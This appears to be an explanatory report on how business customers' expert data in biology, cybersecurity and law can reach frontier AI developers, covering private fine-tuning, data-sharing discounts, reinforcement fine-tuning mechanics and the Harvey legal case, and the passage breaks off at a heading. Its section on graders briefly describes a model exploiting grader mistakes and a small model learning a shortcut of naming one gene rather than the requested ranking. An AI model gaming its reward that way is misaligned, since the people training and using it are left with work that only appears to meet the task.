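# Customer-contributed expert data and frontier AI capability in biology, cybersecurity and law

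## How customers' expertise can reach an AI developer

Large language models, the general AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from public internet text. Much skilled work never appears there because organisations keep it private. Examples include drug companies' failed experiments, law firms' annotated contracts, and security teams' records of flaws they have found but not yet fixed. These records are *expert data*. Many organisations that hold them are customers of *frontier developers*, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general models. Whether the customers' knowledge ends up in those models matters commercially and, in biology and cybersecurity, also for safety.

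Nimbus Therapeutics, a biotech company, is an example of how the exchange can work. A Nimbus director explains on the website of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that the company's chemists want to predict how a molecule will behave in the body before they test it, because each laboratory experiment costs thousands. Amazon Science's *Customized Amazon Nova models improve molecular-property prediction in drug discovery* reports that general models made these predictions poorly. Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite trailed the specialised neural networks that drug companies normally use by 40% to more than 200%, depending on the property. Amazon's researchers then trained Nova 2 Lite further on more than 55,000 molecules labelled with laboratory measurements of 11 properties, such as how quickly the body clears a drug. On 15,000 molecules that were not in the training data, the new model's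 average error was 37% lower than that of the unmodified Nova 2 Lite. It matched or beat the specialised networks on seven of the 11 properties. Nimbus now runs the model, called Novus, on Amazon's cloud.

Novus belongs to Nimbus. Amazon answers no, in AWS's *Amazon Model Training & Privacy*, to the question whether it trains its underlying models on the data with which customers adapt a private version. But Amazon's researchers came away with something. They had tried three ways of rewarding the model for a good prediction. A reward that fell off exponentially with the error gave almost no signal when the model was badly wrong, and a pass/fail reward gave none for gradual improvement. A third formula, the Huber loss, which limits the influence of outliers, worked best, and Amazon published that finding. It contains no Nimbus molecule, and any developer can now apply it to other numerical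 tasks. (Amazon does not state for how many of the 55,000 molecules the measurements were unpublished, so the size of Nimbus's own contribution is unclear.)

### Why a small set of examples can matter

A developer makes a general model in two main stages. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text, or token, in a very large body of writing. In *post-training*, the developer trains it on examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally scores the model's own attempts and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Frontier developers publish little about how they divide training between these stages, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released everything about an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They pre-trained it on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion weighted towards code, mathematics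 and general knowledge, before post-training it. For the larger version, everything before post-training took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine.

A thousand worked answers from a specialist would be lost among 5.9 trillion tokens. In post-training they can change how the model behaves, and one explanation is that the model already has most of what it needs. Researchers call this the superficial alignment hypothesis. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, gave it a measurable form. Take a task *T*, a target score *δ* and a model with weights *θ* (the numbers that store what it has learned). The complexity of the task, given the model, is the length of the shortest program *P* that can use the model and reach the target:

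C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The program has to contain everything that adapts the model to the task, such as training examples, altered weights or a prompt. The information the model already holds about the task is the difference in length between the shortest program that reaches a given score without the model and the shortest that reaches it with the model. Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so the researchers built working programs and used their lengths as upper bounds. Their tasks covered school mathematics, translation and instruction following, and on some of them 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. Models that had only been pre-trained could also do well, but they typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best scores. Post-training shortened the programs by several orders of magnitude.

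Researchers disagree about whether post-training can give a model abilities it did not gain in pre-training. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that 1,000 examples were enough to bring a model's reasoning level with that of an early OpenAI reasoning model, and concludes that post-training can never elicit an ability that pre-training did not supply. Critics cited by Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that performance on many tasks keeps rising with much more post-training than this view would suggest. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) focuses instead on what information the examples carry, and argues that imitation cannot teach a behaviour that none of the examples show.

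The Nimbus case fits this last view best. Nova 2 Lite could not perform the task before its further training, which Amazon's researchers attribute to how far the work lay outside its pre-training data. Closing the gap took tens of thousands of measurements. A model may need only a thousand examples to learn a professional's way of working or standard of judgement, because its pre-training data already contains so much writing by people who work that way. Unpublished assay results are not in that data, so someone has to supply them.

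There is direct evidence for the first sort of expertise, though it comes from Surge AI, a company that sells expert data. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 tasks written by the company's experts, mostly business writing and planning, each with 10 to 40 criteria for marking an answer. Training a small model, with 4 billion parameters, against those criteria raised the share it met by 15.5 percentage points on tasks held back from training. Its scores on two outside tests rose by 8.4 and 10.1 points. A larger frontier model that has already been through far more post-training would probably gain less.

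### Seven routes

A customer's expertise can reach a developer through a private fine-tuned model, data the customer opts in to sharing, tasks and graders shared for evaluation, licensed datasets, joint research, staff who learn the customer's trade, and usage metadata. These routes differ greatly in how much expertise they transfer.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of examples. For a private model, the developer trains a copy reserved for the customer and leaves the general model's weights unchanged. **Fine-tuning a private model therefore does not by itself improve the developer's general model or benefit other customers.** Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* permit training on a customer's fine-tuning materials only for that customer's own use of the service, and OpenAI promises business customers that nobody else will share their custom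 models. With AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025), the service behind Novus, a customer can mix in its data as early as pre-training and keep the scoring program in its own computing environment. OpenAI is ending at least its self-serve fine-tuning, which it closed to new customers in May 2026 and which will accept no new jobs from existing customers from 6 January 2027.

The most straightforward way for customers' expertise to reach a general model is for them to opt in to training. Under the same Anthropic terms, a business that turns on Development Partner Mode allows the company to train models on whatever it submits. OpenAI has a similar setting for customers of its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model, and has offered discounts in return. Employees can also share material on a smaller scale, perhaps without realizing it, by reporting an answer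 with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Anthropic may train on material reported this way, according to its *How do you use personal data in model training?*.

A company can also give a developer material for testing its model. *GPT-Rosalind Delivers Domain-Specific AI for Drug Discovery* reports that Dyno Therapeutics evaluated GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life-sciences model, on unpublished RNA sequences, so that the model could not simply have memorised the answers. Such a test need not teach the model anything, but a developer could easily use it for training. The *grader*, the program or model that scores the answers, is also what a developer needs for *reinforcement fine-tuning*, in which training favours a model's higher-scoring answers. The experiments in *RAR^2* (2026) used half of a set of 1,100 finance and law tasks for training, although experts had written the set as a benchmark.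 Mehta and colleagues designed their criteria for both testing and training from the start. A customer that provides tasks and a grader would be wise to specify in writing which use it intends.

Licensing is a simpler route, in which the developer pays for a dataset and the right to train on it. The seller need not be a customer. Anthropic lists datasets obtained under commercial agreements among its sources of training data, along with the public internet and material from users and crowd workers.

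In joint research, the customer often contributes judgement more than records. Fierce Biotech's *With fine-tuned AI models, OpenAI, Babylon aim to predict clinical trial successes* describes OpenAI's work with Babylon Biosciences, a drug startup, on predicting which clinical trials would succeed. A third company, Sleuth Insights, had collected the data, which included findings from 430 trials, and Babylon's drug hunters built the grader. On a blinded set of studies, a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.84, up from 0.65 for the base model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking of successes above failures. Babylon's chief executive, Sacha Schermerhorn, valued the scepticism his team had put into the model. He said that the predictions of a model trained on the literature are too optimistic at first, because "every molecule ever published has cured some rodent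 model." Another biotech, Insilico Medicine, offers this kind of training as a service through its "gym", which is meant to bring general models up to the level of specialist scientific ones (Fortune, 2026).

This work also teaches the developer's staff. An engineer who has spent months on a drug company's problem knows which properties matter to chemists and which training rewards work, and will use that knowledge to build a better training set next time. Confidentiality clauses cover only part of this knowledge. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make customer content confidential but exempt whatever Anthropic develops independently without it, and in practice it must be hard to separate general lessons from a client's secrets.

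Metadata carries the least expertise to a developer. Amazon notes in AWS's *Encryption of custom models* that it handles usage data, such as timestamps and account IDs, separately from fine-tuning data. Anthropic (2024) said in its terms for customers on Google's cloud that it had no access to prompts and outputs but received usage data to check compliance with its rules. A developer might learn from such records that its legal customers are growing fast and that legal data is worth buying, but a model could not learn any law from them.

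### The default promise not to train

Opting in matters because OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' data by default. OpenAI states in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it does not train on these customers' inputs or outputs unless they explicitly agree. Anthropic's commercial terms state that it "may not train models on Customer Content", which means what the customer submits and what the model returns.

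TechCrunch's *OpenAI will no longer use customer data to train its models* reported that on 1 March 2023 OpenAI changed its API policy so that it would train on customers' data only if they opted in. Developers had complained that OpenAI was profiting from their data, and its president, Greg Brockman, cited customer feedback and emerging legal challenges as reasons for the change. In its 2023 policy, OpenAI acknowledged that it might have used earlier API data for improvements where the customer had not opted out. The cut-off date of 1 March 2023 was still in the policy in July 2026, when ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) logged a revision. Anthropic had banned training on customers' data by March 2024, when the ban appeared in the terms for Google's cloud.

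OpenAI may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, and even then, giving a response a thumbs-up can allow the company to train on the whole conversation. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced a choice about training for users of its consumer plans, but does not apply to business or API use. A chemist who pastes assay results into a personal account therefore gives them far weaker protection than the employer's contract would. Business contracts also have gaps, chiefly over how long a developer may keep prompts and for what purpose, and these gaps were disputed in 2026.

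### Five questions for every case

Announcements of partnerships tend to run together things that need separating. Five questions keep them apart:

1. Did the customer actually share the data with the developer?
2. Could the developer lawfully train on it?
3. Was it new to the developer?
4. Did it make the general model more capable?
5. Is that capability dangerous?

Amazon's staff trained a model on Nimbus's data, but Amazon's policy rules out using that data for the underlying models. Nobody outside the two companies can tell how much of the data was new. Nothing suggests that the general Nova model improved, so there is no known improvement to assess for danger.

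The fourth question is the hardest because it requires a comparison with something that did not happen. The *marginal contribution* of a source of data is how much more capable a model is with that data than it would have been without it. A clean measurement requires training the model twice and changing only the data. Mehta and colleagues could compare their small model before and after training. The Babylon result is harder to interpret because the rise from 0.65 to 0.84 combines the effects of the trial data, the grader and the training procedure, and it also concerns a tailored model. For frontier models, outsiders have almost no evidence. Anthropic describes the training data of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model from June 2026, as a proprietary mix of public internet information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. No one could identify a single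 customer's contribution from that description. Even data that a developer did use may have contributed little at the margin if the developer could have hired experts to write something equivalent.

### Dual-use knowledge

The fifth question depends on whether knowledge is *dual-use*, meaning useful both for legitimate work and for causing serious harm. In biology, for example, a model that helps design a therapeutic protein draws on much of the knowledge someone would need to make a pathogen more dangerous. When OpenAI released its life-sciences model in April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) also reported a call from more than 100 scientists for tighter controls on sensitive biological training data.

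In cybersecurity the two uses are even closer, because defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same weights, but Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted defenders of critical software and released Fable 5 generally with extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's judgement about which help to permit has since changed. With the later Fable 5.1, it kept blocking what it calls "dual-use, potentially risky exchanges" but let every user search source code for vulnerabilities.

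Legal expertise is as confidential as expertise in biology and cybersecurity, but much less dangerous. If a law firm's work product leaked into a general model, clients could lose their secrets, the firm could lose part of its income, and the lawyers might face professional discipline. These harms fall on identifiable people who can go to court over them. A model that drafts better merger agreements does not put a population at risk. Law is a useful comparison because it has the same commercial pressures over expert data as the other two fields, without the catastrophic hazard.

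## OpenAI's discounts for shared fine-tuning data and API traffic

In 2025 OpenAI began offering a discount to companies that shared the datasets they used for reinforcement fine-tuning, but that offer has ended. Since December 2024 it has also given free use of its models to organisations that share their ordinary API traffic, meaning the prompts they send and the answers they receive. This offer was still open in September 2026. A fine-tuning dataset is usually worth more than the same amount of traffic, because it contains problems that specialists selected and a way to tell good answers from bad.

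### How reinforcement fine-tuning works

In supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary kind, a customer provides examples of good answers and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) the customer provides problems and a grader, and the model has to find good answers itself. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* describes the main stages of a run on its service:

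1. The customer uploads a set of tasks, usually with correct answers that only the grader sees, and chooses or writes the grader.
2. The model attempts each task several times. Its output is partly random, so the attempts differ.
3. The grader scores every attempt, normally between 0 and 1.
4. The training software changes the model's weights so that high-scoring attempts, including the reasoning that led to them, become more likely and low-scoring attempts less likely.
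5. At intervals, the software tries the model on validation tasks from outside the training set.

OpenAI also ran safety checks on customers' datasets before training and on the tuned models afterwards, whether or not the customers had agreed to share their data for other purposes.

OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* lists graders that compare two strings, measure how similar two texts are, or run a Python program. A second language model can grade open-ended work such as a legal summary. OpenAI advises customers to show this model examples of great, fair and poor answers, which someone with expertise has to pick.

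OpenAI has not published the exact algorithm behind its service. Methods of this type generally try to maximise a quantity of the following form:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )

Here *x* is a task from the customer's dataset, *y* is an answer from the model with weights *θ*, *r(x, y)* is the grader's score, and E[ ] is the average over tasks and answers. π_θ and π_ref are the probabilities that the model in training and the original model give to possible answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the first has drifted from the second, and *β* sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Without the penalty, training can damage abilities that the grader does not measure, or teach the model to exploit the grader's mistakes.

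Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, is one published method for turning scores into changes in a model's weights. It compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same task. Suppose the model has to work out from a patient's symptoms which gene has mutated, and it produces eight ranked lists of candidates. The grader scores each list as 1 divided by the position of the correct gene, or 0 if the gene is missing. *Recreating OpenAI’s reinforcement fine-tuning demo with Llama models* (2025), an independent experiment with open models, uses this scoring rule. The table compares the rule with a pass/fail grader on invented answers.

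| Answer | Position of correct gene | Score | Score minus average (0.25) | Pass/fail score | Pass/fail score minus average (0.125) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +0.875 |
| 2 | Second | 0.5 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.125 |
| 3 and 4 | Fourth | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |
| 5 to 8 | Missing | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.125 |

Call an answer's difference from the average *A*. Leaving aside the penalty for drift, the update moves the weights in the direction

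(1/8) · Σ Aᵢ ∇_θ log π_θ(yᵢ | x)

which raises the probability of answers with a positive *A* and lowers that of answers with a negative one. (DeepSeek's version also divides each *A* by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which changes its size but not its sign.) With the ranked score, training favours answers 1 and 2, leaves 3 and 4 roughly alone and discourages the rest. With the pass/fail score, it discourages the second-place answer exactly as much as one that missed the gene altogether. For this reason OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* recommends scores that rise gradually as answers improve.

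If all eight lists had missed the gene, every *A* would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task. OpenAI therefore told customers to start with tasks that the model could already solve occasionally. A grader can teach a model to prefer answers that a specialist would accept, provided the model sometimes produces them, but it is a poor way to teach an unpublished laboratory result that the model cannot guess.

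Writing a good grader is difficult. OpenAI warned that a task is too vague for RFT if two careful people often disagree about the right answer. Models also learn shortcuts. In the experiment with open models, a small Llama model lost marks for adding unnecessary text to its list of genes, so it learned to name a single gene instead of giving the ranking requested. A customer that shared a dataset with a working grader would therefore have given OpenAI a good deal of specialist labour along with the tasks.

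### The gene-identification demonstration

OpenAI first showed RFT publicly in December 2024, using it on the gene problem. The models are long out of date, but the demonstration is still an unusually clear example of what outside experts' data could do for a model. In OpenAI's *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, a recording of the event, a computational biologist from Berkeley Lab explains that his group worked with Peter Robinson's laboratory, the Charité hospital in Germany and the Monarch Initiative to extract information from hundreds of published case reports on rare genetic diseases. Each of the roughly 1,100 training examples listed the patient's symptoms, the symptoms that were absent, and the gene responsible. The absent symptoms helped the model rule out genes.

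The grader gave a score of 1 if the correct gene came first in the model's list, about 0.7 if it came second, and closer to zero the further down it appeared. None of the correct genes in the validation set appeared in the training set, so the model could not succeed by memorising which symptoms go with which gene.

On a test of about 200 cases, the small model o1-mini ranked the correct gene first 17% of the time before the training and 31% afterwards. The larger o1, which OpenAI had released the day before, ranked it first 25% of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to build specialized AI models for complex domains* reports that the correct gene appeared somewhere in the tuned model's list up to 45% of the time.

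With 200 cases, the tuned model's lead over o1 is about a dozen patients, which could easily be chance. Its improvement over the untuned o1-mini is too large to be chance. The Berkeley scientist had no fair comparison with existing bioinformatics tools because they normally also use the patient's DNA sequence. He expected the best near-term solution to combine the two approaches.

The case reports were already public. The scientists' contribution was to select them, separate present from absent symptoms and record each answer in a form that software could score. OpenAI could have hired people to do this work. It also said at the event that it used RFT internally to train its frontier models, so a dataset that a customer had prepared for RFT was already close to the form OpenAI would need for training a general model.

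The experiment with open models suggests some caution about how much such training adds. It tested a related but different task, finding the gene behind a trait studied across a whole population. Training on about 600 examples, which cost about $50, raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's share of correct first choices from 24% to 50%, matching a model about nine times larger. However, in 36% of cases the untuned model reasoned for so long that it reached its length limit before listing any genes. Adding one line to the prompt, an instruction to reason in 200 words or less, raised its share of correct first choices to 38% without any training, more than half of the apparent gain.

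The same experiment tested OpenAI's advice about gradual scores. The ranked and pass/fail graders led to about the same share of correct first choices. The ranked grader did significantly better only when the correct gene could appear anywhere in the top five or a longer list.

### From the research programme to the discount

OpenAI launched self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. It later reported that thousands of organisations had used the service to train hundreds of thousands of models, presumably nearly all by the supervised method. When OpenAI added GPT-4o in August 2024, it offered a million free training tokens a day for about a month and asked for no data in return. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) said customer data was "never shared or used to train other models."

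Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) began as a research programme. In December 2024 OpenAI invited applications from universities, researchers and companies whose experts worked on complex tasks. It had already tested RFT with a small group of partners, including Thomson Reuters, for which it adapted o1-mini as a legal assistant. Participants in the programme got early access and were expected to give feedback to help improve the service.

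In April 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced the Pioneers Program, a closer arrangement with a handful of startups in fields such as law, finance, insurance, healthcare and accounting. OpenAI's researchers would help each company train custom models for its three most important uses. They would also work with several companies in each industry to design tests of AI performance. OpenAI planned to publish these tests, which were meant to "guide model development".

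The tests could have mattered more to general models than the custom models did, because a custom model belongs to one customer's business, while any developer can use a published test to learn what tax accountants or insurers consider good work and to measure later models against it. OpenAI's researchers would also have learned what the startups' experts found wrong with existing models. The startups could share this kind of knowledge without handing over any confidential records.

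Later in 2025 OpenAI opened RFT to verified organisations on o4-mini, a small reasoning model, at $100 for each hour of active training. VentureBeat reported that teams would get a 50% discount if they shared their training datasets to help improve future models. OpenAI still promised that customers' data was private by default.

Early customers reported gains. Accordance AI, which works on tax, improved its model's accuracy on complex tax analysis by 39%. Ambience Healthcare trained a model to assign standard ICD-10 codes to medical records that scored 12 points above a physician baseline. SafetyKit, which enforces content rules, raised its model's F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, from 86% to 90%. These results all concern the customers' own tuned models, and VentureBeat does not report which customers, if any, took the discount.

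Sharing data halved the price of using a fine-tuned o4-mini model, from $4 to $2 per million input tokens and from $16 to $8 per million output tokens. Ordinary o4-mini cost $1.10 and $4.40, so even with the discount a customer paid nearly twice the normal rate for its own tuned version. The discount did not apply to training, which OpenAI's *Pricing* for September 2026 lists at $100 an hour with or without sharing.

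Under this arrangement, the reward for sharing depended on how much the customer later used the model, not on the quality of the data. A company would have had to generate 12.5 billion output tokens to save $100,000 on output. A hospital that spent months assembling an excellent set of rare diagnoses but used the resulting model only a few hundred times would have saved almost nothing. The offer made most sense for companies with heavy traffic and data they did not mind giving away. OpenAI paid little for the expertise itself, and the companies with the most valuable datasets had little reason to accept.

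Customers could also share evaluations, meaning the tasks and graders they used to test a model. In return, OpenAI ran up to seven evaluations a week for free. As the Babylon and Dyno cases showed, tasks and graders can be as useful to a developer as training examples. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* lists the same uses for everything a customer shares: measuring quality and informing future evaluation and training.

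### Why OpenAI closed fine-tuning

OpenAI announced the end of its fine-tuning platform on 8 May 2026. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, explains that OpenAI first closed the platform to new customers, and then to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training jobs through 6 January 2027. Their models will keep running until OpenAI retires the general models they are based on, according to an email from the company quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

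RFT, which had only ever been generally available on o4-mini, ended sooner. *Deprecation notice*, a forum post that reproduces another of OpenAI's emails, gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and every version fine-tuned from it. By 21 November, OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list no longer included o4-mini among the models for fine-tuning. The two that remained, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, had no discount for sharing data. A company that had shared its dataset for cheaper use of a tuned o4-mini had therefore lost the discount, although OpenAI may still have the dataset.

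OpenAI's stated reason was that customers no longer needed the service. It told developers that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" and that newer models such as GPT-5.5 followed instructions and formats much better than earlier ones. The Llama model's overlong reasoning fits this explanation, since one sentence in the prompt had fixed most of what seemed to need training. Some developers suspected a different motive. In the OpenAI forum discussion *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one supposed that fine-tuning would have to wait until the company had spare computing power.

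The data does not appear in either explanation. If shared datasets had been making OpenAI's general models much better, OpenAI would have had a good reason to keep RFT going even at a loss, or at least to move it to a newer model when o4-mini became outdated. It did neither, so the most likely inference is that the datasets it received were worth less to it than the cost of running the service.

That does not show that expert datasets in general have little value. Few customers may have shared them, and those who did may have had the least to protect. OpenAI can also hire specialists to write tasks that target the model weaknesses it most wants to fix, instead of taking whatever data customers have.

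The companies with the best data may also have stopped using such services. Sawers quotes comments to similar effect from Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems. Voss said a small elite, including the coding companies Cursor and Cognition, now trains models continuously on its own products with its own specialists and computers, while everyone else has turned to improving the prompts, tools and tests around a model. By this account, OpenAI's self-serve platform was losing both the customers who needed it least and those who could have contributed most.

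OpenAI still offers specialised models. Its November price list includes its own versions for cybersecurity and life sciences, which it sells only to approved customers, and a configuration for legal work. A drug company that would once have tuned a private model can now use one that OpenAI has specialised. This benefits the developer because every approved customer can use the same model, whereas each RFT model served only one.

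According to Sawers, as of May 2026 Google still offered customer fine-tuning for Gemini, and Amazon offered it for Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI's withdrawal is therefore weak evidence about the whole industry.

### Free tokens for ordinary traffic

Sharing traffic takes much less effort than preparing a dataset. An owner of the customer's account switches on a setting that sends OpenAI the prompts and answers from all projects or only some. The offer of free use began in December 2024 and was due to end on 28 February 2025, but OpenAI extended it to the end of April. OpenAI then announced in *Good News! Extended* that the offer would continue indefinitely, and promised 30 days' notice before ending it.

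Eligible customers get up to 1 million free tokens a day on a group of larger models and up to 10 million on a group of smaller ones. In OpenAI's two lowest usage tiers, the limits are 250,000 for the larger models and 2.5 million for the smaller ones. Input and output tokens count toward the quota, which resets at midnight UTC. OpenAI charges in full for any request that would take the day's total over the limit. Fine-tuned models, training, evaluations and tool use do not qualify.

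The value of the offer depends mostly on which models a customer chooses and how much of its traffic is output, since output tokens cost six times as much as input tokens on the models below. The table assumes four-fifths of the tokens are input and the customer uses its whole quota every day of the year. Prices are September 2026 list prices for models eligible that month.

| Daily quota | Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Value per year |
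|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | GPT-5.5 | $5 / $30 | $3,650 |
| 10 million | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2 / $12 | $14,600 |
| 10 million | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $1,460 |

A customer that used GPT-5.5 and Terra up to the limit would save $18,250 a year, or $5,110 with Luna as its small model. In the lower tiers, the maximum saving on the same assumptions is about $4,560. If every token were output, the saving on the most expensive combination would be $54,750, but real requests always contain some input.

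(GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest large model that qualified for free tokens in September, gives the same result as GPT-5.5 at its ordinary price. *Sol now costs over 20% less* records that price as $5 and $30 before a temporary cut to $4 and $20, which OpenAI later scheduled to end on 30 November.)

These sums probably overstate what the tokens are worth. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and at that price the large-model quota would be worth about $1,300 a year. OpenAI presumably spends even less to supply the tokens. The saving may be welcome to a startup with a small budget, but for a pharmaceutical company it is trivial compared with the cost of producing the data in its prompts.

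OpenAI could receive a great deal of text in return for the discounts. A customer that used both quotas in full would share about 4 billion tokens a year. Roughly 1,500 such customers would together share as many tokens in a year as the Allen Institute used to pre-train Olmo 3 (5.9 trillion). But the number of tokens is a bad measure of how much expertise the text contains, because part of it comes from OpenAI's own models and companies often send nearly the same prompt thousands of times with only a name or a document changed.

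API traffic also lacks the most useful part of an RFT dataset, a reliable judgment of whether the answer is right. A chemist's prompt shows what chemists ask and perhaps which compounds interest them, but usually not whether the model's answer proved correct in the laboratory. Sometimes the chemist corrects a mistake in the next message. A developer could learn from these corrections, but a person or a program still has to find them and judge whether they are right.

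This may explain why OpenAI describes the uses of shared traffic so broadly. The company does not commit to training on everything it receives, and it may use traffic to see what customers do with its models, find common failures and decide what to test next. These uses can improve a later model even if none of the customer's text enters its training data.

### Who cannot share, and what sharers should leave out

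The sharing terms exclude many of the organisations with the most valuable knowledge. Customers with *zero data retention* (ZDR), under which OpenAI does not store prompts and answers after responding, cannot share any data, and enterprise customers cannot share their traffic. Large drug companies, law firms and banks have strong reasons to buy these contracts, so the free tokens will tend to attract startups, independent developers and others with fewer secrets.

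Customers who can share must confirm that they have the necessary permissions, and OpenAI asks them not to include "any sensitive, confidential, or proprietary information". Read literally, this excludes most of the information that makes a company's expertise scarce. A biotech company could not share its failed experiments, a law firm could not share a client's contract, and a security company could not share a flaw that its customer had not yet fixed. The gene dataset would have been acceptable because its facts came from published reports and only their arrangement was new.

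This condition protects OpenAI as well as its customers. If a company shares someone else's secrets, OpenAI can point out that it had asked for none. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell how well customers follow the condition. An employee working on a project with sharing switched on may not know about the setting, which only an account owner can change. OpenAI tries to reduce the personal information in data before training on it, but a trade secret, such as an unpublished chemical structure, may contain no personal information for a privacy filter to remove.

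Under these terms, a careful customer could therefore share knowledge of how to do a job, but not the confidential facts of any particular case. That is a fairly narrow range of expertise, but it can still be valuable. For example, an experienced tax adviser could invent cases that test a difficult rule, and supply correct answers and a strict grader, without revealing anything about a client. But the adviser would be doing skilled work for OpenAI in exchange for cheaper tokens, and could probably earn more by selling the same work.

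### Anthropic's programme and consumer chats

Anthropic asks businesses for a narrower type of data. Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* invites them to share sessions from Claude Code, its programming tool, which it uses to improve its services and train its models. The programme covers only sessions that run through Anthropic's own API, and excludes chats in the Claude apps and unrelated API calls. Anthropic keeps the data for up to two years, even if the organisation leaves sooner, and tells all the organisation's members about its participation. As with OpenAI, customers with ZDR cannot join. Anthropic mentions no discount or other payment.

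Programming sessions can reveal more about whether a model succeeded than most business traffic does. A session may record a request, the model's changes to the code, an error message, a second attempt and finally a test that passes. The test partly serves as a grader because it shows which attempt solved the problem. Anthropic says it wants to learn from developers' actual workflows and improve Claude's coding for all users, which makes coding sessions one of the clearest routes from a customer's work to a general model.

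Sessions from a security company could also show how someone found, confirmed and repaired a vulnerability. That would be useful training data for defence, and much of it would be equally useful for attack. Anthropic's description of the programme does not mention treating such sessions separately.

Consumers have different defaults. OpenAI can train on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out, and so can Anthropic since it changed its terms in 2025. Many people never change a default, so both companies probably get far more training data from consumers than from businesses, and they give consumers nothing extra for it.

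Some of those chats come from doctors, lawyers and scientists who use personal accounts at work. But they are mixed with millions of conversations about recipes, homework and holidays, and often lack the context needed to judge whether the user knows the subject. A developer would have to find the expert conversations before it could learn much from them.

### What the companies have not disclosed

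OpenAI has not published how many customers shared RFT datasets, how large the datasets were or which fields they came from. The figure of hundreds of thousands of fine-tuned models dates from before RFT existed and does not count customers who shared data separately. There is also no public count of the organisations that accept free tokens, or of those in Anthropic's programme. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI received thousands of biology tasks through these offers or none.

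There is also no public evidence that shared data made any general model more capable. Later OpenAI models are much better at medicine, law and programming than o4-mini, but they also had more computing power, better training methods and data from other sources. OpenAI could measure the effect of the shared data fairly cheaply by training a small model with and without it, but it has not published results from such a test.

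## Law: Harvey, Thomson Reuters and the move to general models

OpenAI built custom models with Harvey, a legal AI startup, and with Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw. General models overtook Harvey's specialised system within about a year, and in 2026 Anthropic began selling its own legal tools. Some executives suspect that AI developers learn their customers' trades by serving them. There is good evidence that general models improved at legal work, but little evidence that clients' files were the reason.

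### Harvey's case-law model

Winston Weinberg, a lawyer, and Gabriel Pereyra, a former DeepMind researcher, founded Harvey in 2022. They wanted a model that could answer a client's question thoroughly and cite court decisions. According to OpenAI's *Harvey*, the startup first tried OpenAI's public fine-tuning service and then retrieval, in which software searches a database and passes what it finds to the model. Weinberg said retrieval alone could handle only very simple questions, whereas litigators look for material to support an argument.

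OpenAI and Harvey therefore trained a custom version of GPT-4 on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of extra material, starting with Delaware case law and then expanding to the whole United States. LawSites' *Harvey AI to Move Out of Early Access Phase* (2024) reports that the finished product combined this model with a search system and with software that checked for invented cases and weakly supported claims.

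Harvey's lawyers explained to OpenAI how they do research. The founders called this "process data", meaning the steps a lawyer takes on first seeing a merger agreement or a new case. Weinberg said none of it was publicly available. Court decisions are public, so OpenAI could get those without Harvey. In May 2024, almost half of Harvey's 120 employees were lawyers, and most of them were studying how lawyers carry out particular tasks.

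Harvey tested the model by showing lawyers at 10 of the largest law firms the model's answers next to GPT-4's answers to the same questions. The lawyers preferred the custom model 97% of the time. OpenAI also reports an 83% increase in factual responses, but does not give the number of questions or define a factual response. Weinberg said the lawyers usually chose the custom model's answer because it was longer and more complete, and people comparing answers side by side often favour the longer one. It is unclear whether GPT-4 could search case law during the test. If it could not, the 97% preference was partly due to the search system.

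### General models overtake it

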